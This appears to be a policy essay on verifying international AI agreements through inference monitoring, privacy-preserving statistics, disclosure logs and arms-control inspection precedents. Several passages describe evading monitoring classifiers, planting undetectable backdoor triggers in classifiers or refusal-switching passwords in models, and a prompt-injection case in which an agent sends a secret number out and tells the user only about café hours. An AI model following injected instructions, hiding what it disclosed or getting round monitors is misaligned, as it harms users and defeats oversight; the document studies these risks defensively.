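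That calculation treats each request as a separate chance of detection. But a state that found a style of wording the classifier misses could use it for all 1,000 requests. It could also agree on code words, or divide the work into pieces that look harmless. The strict version is a good defence against careless violators, but how well it would work against careful ones depends largely on whether Y can keep testing it.

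A treaty could also require several flags from the same account before anyone reads anything. Apple proposed a similar rule in 2021 for matching customers' photographs against known images of child abuse. Its staff would have looked at an account only after about 30 matches. In the example with one false alarm per 1,000 conversations, an account with 300 conversations a month would have about a 0.0016% chance of collecting five or more false flags in a month. Among 100 million such accounts, about 1,600 would reach that threshold each month, compared with 30 million individual false flags.

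In practice, false flags would cluster on certain users. A student of chip design or a researcher who studies training methods would trigger the classifier repeatedly, so the accounts that crossed the threshold would include those of many lawful specialists. The provider would also have to link verdicts to accounts and keep them for the month. A violator could spread the work over many accounts, which Ansari lists among the threats to monitoring at inference.

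### What one bit per conversation can carry

A verdict with two possible values carries at most one bit, so a billion verdicts a day could carry up to 125 megabytes. If Y allowed only one conversation in 1,000 to be flagged, the verdicts could still carry about 1.4 megabytes a day, roughly the text of two or three long novels.

Whoever writes the classifier decides what the bit means. X could write one that flags forbidden chip research and also any conversation that mentions a certain minister, and Y would see only a few unexplained flags, if it saw them at all. The classifier could also leak a text one bit at a time. Each follow-up question sends the letter through again, so the classifier could answer a different yes-or-no question about it on each turn. Ten answers are enough to pick one diagnosis from a list of 1,000, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and 33 are enough to single out one person among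 eight billion.

Escalation makes the leak much larger, because a flag sends the complete conversation to a committee that includes X's own nationals. A hidden trigger could therefore let X obtain particular documents.

Y could limit the damage by controlling how the verdicts reach X. If X received one daily count instead of a billion separate verdicts, the count would carry at most 30 bits. The flagged items could stay encrypted in the data centre until both sides agreed to open them, and Y could insist on a daily limit to the number opened. But X's inspectors would then depend on Y to carry out the escalation honestly, and checking this would require the kind of outside record that the gateway devices are meant to provide.

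The most similar commercial system is Private Safety Processing, which gives OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. Customers receive the full alert, can investigate it in their own records and can choose to share material if they want to appeal. Users under a treaty classifier would have no such remedy unless somebody told them about the flag. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of such designs.

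The information revealed by OpenAI's system also adds up over time. If a review could return any of ten categories at four levels of severity, or no alert (invented figures), it could reveal up to 5.4 bits. A year of daily reviews could reveal up to 244 bytes about one customer. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, note that OpenAI limits each signal but that the total across repeated reviews remains an open issue.

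### Reporting totals or topics

Inspectors might learn enough from statistics about all conversations. A plain total can still expose someone, because an observer who knows the total for everybody except the patient can subtract. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. Its definition compares the reports that a program would produce with and without one person's data. For every possible set of results S, it requires

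P(result in S with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without the person)

and the same with the two sides exchanged. A small ε means strong protection. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. For a count in which each person appears at most once, the program can meet the definition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. The typical error is then √2/ε, or about 14 people.

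The values of ε from repeated reports add up. A count published daily with ε = 0.1 reaches a total ε of 36.5 in a year, which gives almost no privacy guarantee to someone who appears in it every day. To keep the whole year within ε = 1, the program would have to use ε = 1/365 per day, and the typical error would rise to about 516.

An error of 516 hardly matters in a total of a million flags, but even an exact total would not expose the violators in the earlier example. If the classifier produces a million false alarms a day at random, the number varies by about 1,000 from day to day, so 900 genuine flags would not stand out from that variation. Inspectors could use a noisy total to see that requests about chip design had jumped by 50,000 in a week, but not to detect a single small project. The parties would also have to generate the noise jointly, because otherwise the host could choose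 it to hide an awkward number.

Topic summaries give more detail. Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024, uses a model to note the subject of each conversation. It groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another automated check looks for any remaining private information. Analysts see only the descriptions and sizes of the groups. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Anthropic then applied it to a million real conversations with Claude.

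Clio's privacy depends on a model following instructions, which is weaker than a mathematical guarantee. Urania, which Google researchers presented in 2025, adds such a guarantee, differential privacy. It adds noise when it groups conversations and when it selects keywords that occur often enough in each group, and a model then writes the summary from the keywords alone. In the researchers' tests, an attacker trying to tell whether a particular conversation had been in the data did little better than guessing against Urania and somewhat better against a system modelled on Clio. PrivCert, from September 2026, uses the same kind of guarantee to certify how much the data support a statement.

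Treaty monitors using these systems would not see the smallest projects. The minimum group size that protects a patient with a rare disease would also hide a team of ten people doing forbidden research, and a team that knew the minimum could stay below it. Shiina and colleagues similarly argue that companies investigating rare failures or suspected abuse may need more context than aggregate patterns provide. Topic summaries would be more useful for rules about scale, such as a limit on the share of a country's AI use that goes to chip design.

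### Showing users every disclosure

Shiina and colleagues assume that some user data will have to leave the protected environment. Their system, CORDE, published in November 2026, lets data derived from a user's text leave only after the program has recorded the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read.

The model and the log run in two separate trusted execution environments. Before sending anything out from the model, the program submits a record to the log and waits for confirmation. If none arrives, it sends nothing. The log numbers each user's records in sequence and signs the latest number when users request their records. A user who receives the signed number 57 but only 56 records knows that one is missing. The user's software also checks that the model writes to the same log that the user reads, because a provider could otherwise show the user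 a second log that hides some of what the model sent.

The researchers gave an AI agent a secret reference number and asked it not to share it. The agent then looked up a café's opening hours on a web page that contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address. The agent obeyed and told the user only the opening hours. The log recorded the complete outgoing request. A second program investigated the saved conversation inside the protected environment, found the malicious page, and sent the provider a report that left out the secret number.

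Logging made the average task only 0.44% longer (154.34 seconds, against 153.66 without it) across 723 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which agents repeatedly call outside services. All 13,402 requests that the outside services received matched a record in the log. The log could accept about 880 records a second. At that speed, it could easily record a million flags a day (about 12 a second), and 14 such logs could record a verdict on every one of a billion conversations a day.

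CORDE makes disclosures visible but does not prevent them or limit their total. It also assumes that the provider wants to keep its users' trust and so will avoid tricks that leave a trace, such as logging an encrypted message that only the provider can read. A foreign government that had written the classifier would care less about keeping the trust of Y's citizens. The patient could see from the log that X had received the words "not permitted", but not why. The log would help more when a conversation went to the committee, since it would record which text people had read. A treaty would probably have to delay notice to the user, as the replacement agreement with Canada does for airline passengers, so that a violator did not learn of the investigation.

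The table compares what the options would reveal.

| Method | What leaves the data centre | What it could reveal about the patient | Main weakness for inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict per conversation | One bit each time | Whatever the classifier's author chose to ask | Most flags are false when violations are rare |
| Committee review | Complete flagged conversations | Everything in the letter, if flagged | Workload and secrecy |
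| Noisy total | One number a day | Almost nothing, if the noise is large enough for repeated reports | Small projects disappear |
| Topic summaries | Descriptions and sizes of groups | Little, unless a private detail slips through | Groups below the minimum size disappear |
| Logged disclosure | Whatever the other rules allow, with a record for the user | The same, but the patient can find out | Early notice could warn violators |

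### The fear that the scanner will find new uses

Many people who accept the treaty's purpose would still oppose the scanner. Building it is expensive and controversial, but once it reads every conversation in a country, a government can redirect it by changing one file, and will be tempted to look for tax fraud, leaks to journalists or criticism of the president. The hidden classifier in Scher and Thiergart's proposal makes this worse, because neither the public nor the host state could see that the target had changed.

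Supporters can offer to publish the classifier. This would expose a crude change of purpose, but violators could practise evading their own copy. As a compromise, experts from both sides could examine the program in a sealed room and publish its hash, the definitions it applies and its error rates. Examination has limits because a classifier consists of numbers rather than a list of banned topics. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a trigger that no efficient tester will find by trying inputs. The parties would do better to train it together from an agreed set of examples and repeat the training to check that the result is the same.

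Another possible safeguard is to fix the scope of the search. The treaty could list the forbidden subjects, and attestation could confirm that servers run only the approved version of the classifier. But the parties would have to approve new versions regularly as research methods and evasion tactics changed, and each update would be an opportunity to widen the search.

With joint approval, no single state could make that change. Apple's plan for photographs had a similar rule: an image could enter the list only if child-protection organisations in at least two countries under different governments had supplied it. Critics were not satisfied, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. Joint approval protects Y from X, but it does not protect citizens if X and Y agree to work together, and both governments might want to find dissidents. An independent court or supervisory body with a veto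 would protect citizens better, and the EU's Court of Justice would probably require one.

### The European argument over private messages

The EU has been having this argument about messaging services since 2022, when the Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse. Opponents call it Chat Control. The original text covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

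A temporary exception to EU privacy rules already lets services scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. The exception dates from 2021 and was to last three years, but the EU extended it to April 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted a new interim regulation, which expires on 3 April 2028. Encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

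The permanent law is still under negotiation. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), published on 1 December by the volunteer-run website anoni.net, reports that negotiators had provisionally taken encrypted content out of the text. They had not settled whether voluntary scanning could extend to new images and grooming, or whether a judge would have to approve the scanning of specific targets. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) described the dispute in June as a choice between letting services scan all users voluntarily and making them scan suspects. Parliament insists on targeted scanning with a judge's permission, while the Commission and the Council disagree, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). The next round of talks is due on 8 December.

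Supporters of the law say that children's safety is at risk without a quick agreement. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down abuse images, gave this warning to the Irish government, which is chairing the Council.

The European record gives opponents of content checks in an AI treaty a good argument that such checks may last longer and cover more than first agreed. A three-year exception will have lasted well beyond its first deadline, and there is pressure to move from recognising known images to judging new ones and private conversations. That step resembles moving from comparing tokens in a re-run to interpreting what a prompt means. But the record also shows that political resistance can work. Encrypted messages have been dropped from the proposal for now, and the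 exception still covers only child sexual abuse.

Targeted scanning, which Parliament prefers, would also greatly reduce the problem of false alarms. Suppose a whistleblower or the power readings at a data centre point to one organisation, which sends 10,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are forbidden. The classifier that flagged a million innocent conversations in the whole population would flag 9 innocent requests here and 900 forbidden ones, so 99% of the flags would be correct. Inspectors would not read anyone else's text, but they would need other evidence before they could start scanning.

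### When permitted and forbidden prompts look alike

Even a perfect reader could not always tell from the text whether a use is forbidden. Suppose a programmer asks a model to make matrix multiplication run faster on a certain chip. Weather forecasters need such code, and so does a laboratory trying to train a forbidden model more cheaply. The prompts, answers and token counts could be identical in both cases, and the difference would be how the programmer used the code.

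Reading more requests together can help, for example by exposing threats disguised as routine research, and this is one of OpenAI's reasons for Private Safety Processing. But such a system can connect only requests sent to the same provider. A state could send one question to each of several services, or have its own staff do the step that would reveal the forbidden use.

Treaty drafters could make the rule simpler. Scher and Thiergart point out that a ban on all cybersecurity content may be easier to enforce than a ban on offensive cyber operations, because only the narrower ban requires a judgement about purpose. But the broad ban would also stop a hospital from asking how to repair its network. For AI research, drafters could permit sensitive subjects only for licensed institutes and have inspectors visit them, but they would have to decide who deserved a licence.

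Scher and Thiergart also suggest training models to refuse requests that would break international agreements. No outsider would have to read users' requests or the model's answers, and each answer would take no extra computing. However, a developer working for the violating state could build in a secret password that switches the refusals off, and the model would still have to tell the forecaster's requests from the laboratory's. They estimate that the method would take between one and a hundred years to develop.

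They are more confident about evidence from people. They rate whistleblower protection, including guarantees of asylum, and interviews with AI staff on neutral ground as highly feasible within a year. An engineer who worked on the faster code would probably know which model it was for, even if no prompt mentioned it.

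## Why would governments object, and what could they be offered?

Suppose the text comes from an intelligence analyst instead of a patient. The analyst pastes in the transcript of a phone call between two foreign officials and asks a model to translate it and pick out anything about a planned missile test. A foreign inspector who read this prompt would learn which officials the analyst's service is watching, that it can listen to their phones, and that it does not yet know the date of the test. Once warned, the officials would change phones. If the transcript came from an informer in the room, their police would look for the informer.

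American agencies sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. A provider under a treaty could not do this, because it would have to produce the text behind any hash the verifier picked.

### What suppliers have already seen

A provider's logs can expose a state operation in detail. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The company could describe the operation phase by phase because the attackers' instructions had passed through its servers.

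Business records contain less, but they can still confirm a suspicion. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft commissioned a review, and in September it switched off some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. According to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, the reviewers used the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and never opened the customer's content. Their evidence on the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services supported parts of the Guardian's account. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to verify a treaty from metadata, but it would also give an intelligence service a reason to keep the metadata secret as well as the content.

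Usage figures also reflect the course of a war. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported, citing internal company information, that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI tools in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the attack of 7 October 2023. An enemy who saw such figures in real time would know when a campaign was intensifying, even without access to any prompts.

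Governments therefore try to keep their suppliers out. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had installed a version of GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a network with no internet connection. The model could read the agencies' files without learning from them or from the questions, so nothing from either could later appear in an answer to other users.

At such a site, the gateway device designed for commercial data centres would be a foreign processor on a classified network. Counter-intelligence officers have reason to be wary of harmless-looking objects. In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden seal, which hung in his residence until technicians found a microphone inside it in 1952. The microphone had no battery or wires and transmitted only when Soviet agents aimed a radio beam at it.

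### The exemptions already in AI law

Legislators have largely accepted these objections. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If an army's planning tool is later used for flood relief or ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a similar gap. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

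States could agree to inspections in a separate treaty despite these clauses, but copying the clauses into it would not work. Both texts define the exemption by purpose, and an inspector cannot tell the purpose of a computation without reading it. A company might serve the patient and the defence ministry with the same model on the same chips. If the ministry's share were exempt, the company could label any suspicious work as defence, and the verifier could not disprove it.

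### What governments have said

Official statements in 2025 and 2026 have dealt mostly with who should make rules for AI and hardly at all with how to verify compliance.

The United States has opposed international control of AI. In September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but this system would use AI to enforce the ban on biological weapons, not inspect AI. The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. On 23 September 2026 he told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

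China supports international rules in general terms. Its ambassador told the same meeting that countries should cooperate and give development and security equal weight, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a dispatch from the state news agency Xinhua. Beijing's July 2025 action plan for global AI governance lists respect for sovereignty among its principles, which would give Chinese negotiators a ready reason to refuse intrusive checks.

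France came closest to asking for verification. Its foreign minister urged states to write rules within the UN, strengthen safeguards and set up a global governance mechanism, although the summary by 尚 and 谭 mentions neither inspectors nor methods. Britain's foreign secretary spoke of making companies more transparent and preventing accidents. Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control.

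In a more explicit proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Council for evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Two days later, at the end of a Washington summit, the American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording, which refers to exchanging views on risks and benefits but does not mention inspections, logs or verification. As of 17 November, the next talks had not yet taken place, and neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*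 (2026). Such a channel needs no access to anyone's computers, which may be why the two governments could agree on it.

### What analysts expect them to say

Analysts have had to guess how governments would respond to a real inspection proposal. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024) expected on-site inspections to raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty. They thought a state's willingness to accept inspections would depend on how much it distrusted the other side and how much it feared advanced AI. Scher and colleagues suppose that some militaries and intelligence agencies would want no monitoring of their data centres at all.

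In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs to each other. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that lets a country confirm an adversary's compliance also lets it see where to strike. Daley thinks AI could make this worse. Better software would help inspectors find violations, but it would also help them infer secrets from the same data. The host would then restrict the data, and domestic opponents of the agreement would use the remaining doubt to demand more checks.

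Governments may also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse monitoring. Daley points out that a state expecting a lasting advantage from its lead in AI would not want to give its rivals warning, however discreet the inspectors were. No technical design would persuade such a state to agree.

The nuclear test ban shows how such a negotiation can end. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying a ban on underground tests required inspectors on the ground. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests. An AI treaty could similarly leave out secret data centres if governments cannot agree on inspections.

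### Inspecting a site that may hide its secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, covers military sites. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. Only the executive council of the organisation that runs the convention can stop the inspection, by a vote of three-quarters of all council members within 12 hours.

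The convention's verification annex protects the host through managed access. After the inspectors reach the country, the host has up to 108 hours before it must let them into the site. During that time it may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of chemical samples to whether listed chemicals are present, so that inspectors do not learn the recipe of a new fuel or explosive. It may have the inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to a room. The visit lasts at most 84 hours unless both sides extend it.

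In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. If it has covered a tank, for example, it might lift a corner of the cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. A host that gives less than full access has to find another way to address the suspicion.

Nobody knows how well this would work in a real dispute, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. No government asked for one in Syria, even though the convention's inspectors said for years that its declaration of chemical weapons was incomplete. The convention's main success, the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents by July 2023, relied on routine inspections of sites that states had declared themselves.

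The United States also allows its president to refuse an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention if it may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such right. This power comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for making private companies obey a treaty. When the Senate approved the convention, it required that no sample taken in the United States go to a foreign laboratory. Senators might well treat classified prompts the same way, which would rule out sending them to a sealed facility abroad.

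Managed access would suit a rule about buildings or chips, since a host can cover screens and papers while an inspector counts machines. It would work less well for inference, because the annex lets a host cover and switch off computers, the machines inspectors would need to examine under an AI treaty. Nerve agents can leave traces in soil and on walls for weeks, whereas a computation leaves none once somebody has deleted the files. The delay before entry would also be a problem, because 10,000 chips could complete nearly four training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in 108 hours and the operator could still have time to wipe the disks.

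### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a closer equivalent of the sealed re-run. They can measure radiation through the wall of a container to confirm that it holds a real warhead component. But a full measurement would also reveal the plutonium's mass and composition and hints of its shape, which weapon designers guard closely. An information barrier takes the full measurement inside a closed box, compares it with agreed thresholds, and shows the inspectors only a green or red light.

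Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such a system from 1996 under the name Trilateral Initiative. The box was to answer three questions:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is there less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, as in weapons-grade material?
- Is the mass above an agreed minimum?

In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors a related system that checked six properties of a real weapon component without displaying the data. A Russian laboratory demonstrated another in 2009.

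The host needed to know that the box leaked nothing (certification). The inspectors, who could not see the data behind the green light, needed to know that the light was accurate (authentication). The usual proposal is for the two sides to build the box together from simple parts and make several identical copies. The inspectors then choose at random which copy to use and which to take home and dismantle. Britain and Norway tried joint construction in a project that began in 2007.

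The engineering advanced further than the politics. The three parties ended the Trilateral Initiative in 2002, and no state has ever had a warhead measured through an information barrier under a treaty. Inspectors have used a much simpler method under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which let them hold a neutron detector to an object that the host called non-nuclear to confirm that it was not nuclear.

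A sealed machine that re-runs a prompt and reports "match" or "no match" is an information barrier for text, so this approach may suit checking which model ran better than it suits any other part of AI verification. But a host can falsify a log, while it cannot change the isotopes in a piece of plutonium. A large data centre also produces billions of answers a day, whereas a warhead component can sit in a numbered container for decades. Finally, the barrier confirms that a declared object is genuine, but the parties to an AI treaty would worry most about undeclared work.

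### Exempting secret sites

Governments would probably prefer to leave military and intelligence data centres out of the treaty altogether. The arithmetic shows how much that would concede. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1,000 exempt chips perform 10¹⁸, and they reach the MIRI draft's limit for training a new model in

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

The table shows other sizes. The last column assumes the speed of the gateway designers' example data centre, where 100,000 chips generate 17 trillion tokens a day.

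| Exempt chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (ban on new models) | Time to 10²³ FLOP (ban on further training) | Answers of 1,000 tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 year | 36 days | 5.4 million |
| 140 | 83 days | 8 days | 24 million |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 28 hours | 170 million |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 hours | 1.7 billion |

An exemption for 32 chips would cover a good deal of office work, enough for an agency to give each of 50,000 employees about 100 answers a day, but it would not cover bulk surveillance. According to the Guardian, officers in Unit 8200 spoke of handling "a million calls an hour". Writing 1,000 tokens about each of those calls would take about 140 chips, not counting the compute needed to read the transcripts, and the same chips could train a forbidden model in less than three months. AI agents that write millions of tokens to finish a task would use up a small exemption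 even faster.

Once a state had such an exemption, the monitoring tools that companies use today would be little help against abuse. Ansari rated seventeen of twenty mechanisms inadequate against a state that runs the service itself. Most of them rely on the platform to count, filter or block requests honestly, and a state with its own data centre can bypass the platform. Ansari rated the other three partially adequate. Attestation and the cryptographic signing of a model's calls to outside tools are only as safe as the companies that hold the keys. Rate limits still bind a state that needs a commercial platform to work at scale.

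These ratings are one researcher's judgement of mechanisms inside commercial services, and they do not measure how well foreign inspectors would do with their own equipment at the boundary of a site. But an exemption would remove that equipment, leaving the verifier with satellites, informers and intercepted messages.

A treaty could instead exempt a declared number of chips. Under International Atomic Energy Agency rules, states without nuclear weapons may similarly withdraw nuclear material from inspection for uses such as submarine reactor fuel. The state must tell the agency the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. No state has used this provision, although Australia's and Brazil's submarine plans would require it.

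Inspectors would have to check the number of chips by entering the building or watching every delivery, and some defence ministries would consider even the number secret. But states have exchanged such facts before. Scher and colleagues point out that START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, included a classified agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic arms.

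The treaty could make a larger exemption safer by using the slow links that Scher and Thiergart suggest for ordinary data centres. If a state divided 1,000 exempt chips into groups of 16 connected by such links, each group would need about two years for a forbidden training run, and inspectors could check the cables without looking at any screens. Better distributed training would weaken this safeguard. The site also could not run any model too large for 16 chips, which may rule out the largest ones.

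### Lighter checks and meters

The MIRI draft offers secret sites a different kind of inspection instead of an exemption. Article VII would let the treaty's technical body adjust its methods to a facility's sensitivity. Sensitive sites might have more automated checks, less physical access for foreigners, and stricter security when inspectors enter. If no method gives enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Scher and colleagues hope this flexibility would make the agreement more acceptable, but they concede that other states might find it unfair.

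If a sensitive category of chips were monitored by a lighter method, a cheating state could also do its forbidden work on those chips. To prevent this, the lighter method would need to detect hidden training as reliably as the ordinary one, or the treaty would have to limit how many chips a state could place in the category. A military that feared listening devices might prefer a human inspector, whom it could escort and send home, to an automated sensor that stayed on site.

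Inspections from outside a site have worked for large objects. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years. They could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not go inside the trucks or the plant. Inspectors at a data centre's gate would have less to look for, because a trained model can be carried out on a drive that fits in a pocket.

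Meters for power and chip-hours would reveal less than any device that handles traffic. Inspectors would receive one number for a long period and no hashes. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 278,000 chip-hours, or 32 chips running for a year, so a site whose meter stayed below that figure could not have completed one. Above it, the total could not show whether the site had trained a model, because a chip-hour of translation counts the same as a chip-hour of training. Wasil and colleagues warn that estimates of computation from electricity may reveal only large violations. Detailed power patterns might do better. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* cites early results suggesting that they can help distinguish training from other work.

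But detailed patterns would also show when an operation was under way, and even long averages can reveal one. If a military used ten times its normal computing for three days, the average for that month would rise by 90%, and for the quarter by 30%. Operators could hide such peaks by keeping the chips busy with meaningless calculations, as military radio links have long sent filler between messages. Running 1,000 chips all year at 700 watts each uses about 6 million kilowatt-hours, which costs little compared with the chips. But the meter would then show 8.8 million chip-hours, enough for more than thirty forbidden training runs, and because the filler could hide such a run too, the inspectors would have to rely on the slow links again.

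### Joint checks inside the building

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks the protected environments in today's chips are probably good enough for checking commercial models, but would not assume that they can keep state secrets from a country such as China or the United States. Harack proposes combining hashes with a data centre that both sides guard. A military would still have to send its prompts there, and a legislature might object to that, as the American rule on chemical samples suggests.

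Governments could keep the prompts at the secret site if the information barrier were installed there. The two sides would build a set of identical re-run machines, and the inspectors would pick one to install at the site and others to dismantle. Cleared officers would load the sampled prompts while the inspectors watched the outside of the machine until it showed a single result for the whole day's sample. The host would never let a machine that had processed its secrets leave the building, so the inspectors could examine only the unused copies. The hashes for the sample would also have to come from a recorder the inspectors trusted, which would put a second jointly built device on the classified network.

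The choice of inspectors could remove some suspicion. The Lowy Institute argues that a verifier with its own AI laboratories might treat them leniently or use inspections to learn rivals' methods. It proposes Australia as a verifier because it has no frontier models, but acknowledges that China and the United States would not trust an American ally equally. A country without AI laboratories may have little use for a company's training methods, but its intelligence service, or an ally's, would still be interested in the analyst's transcript.
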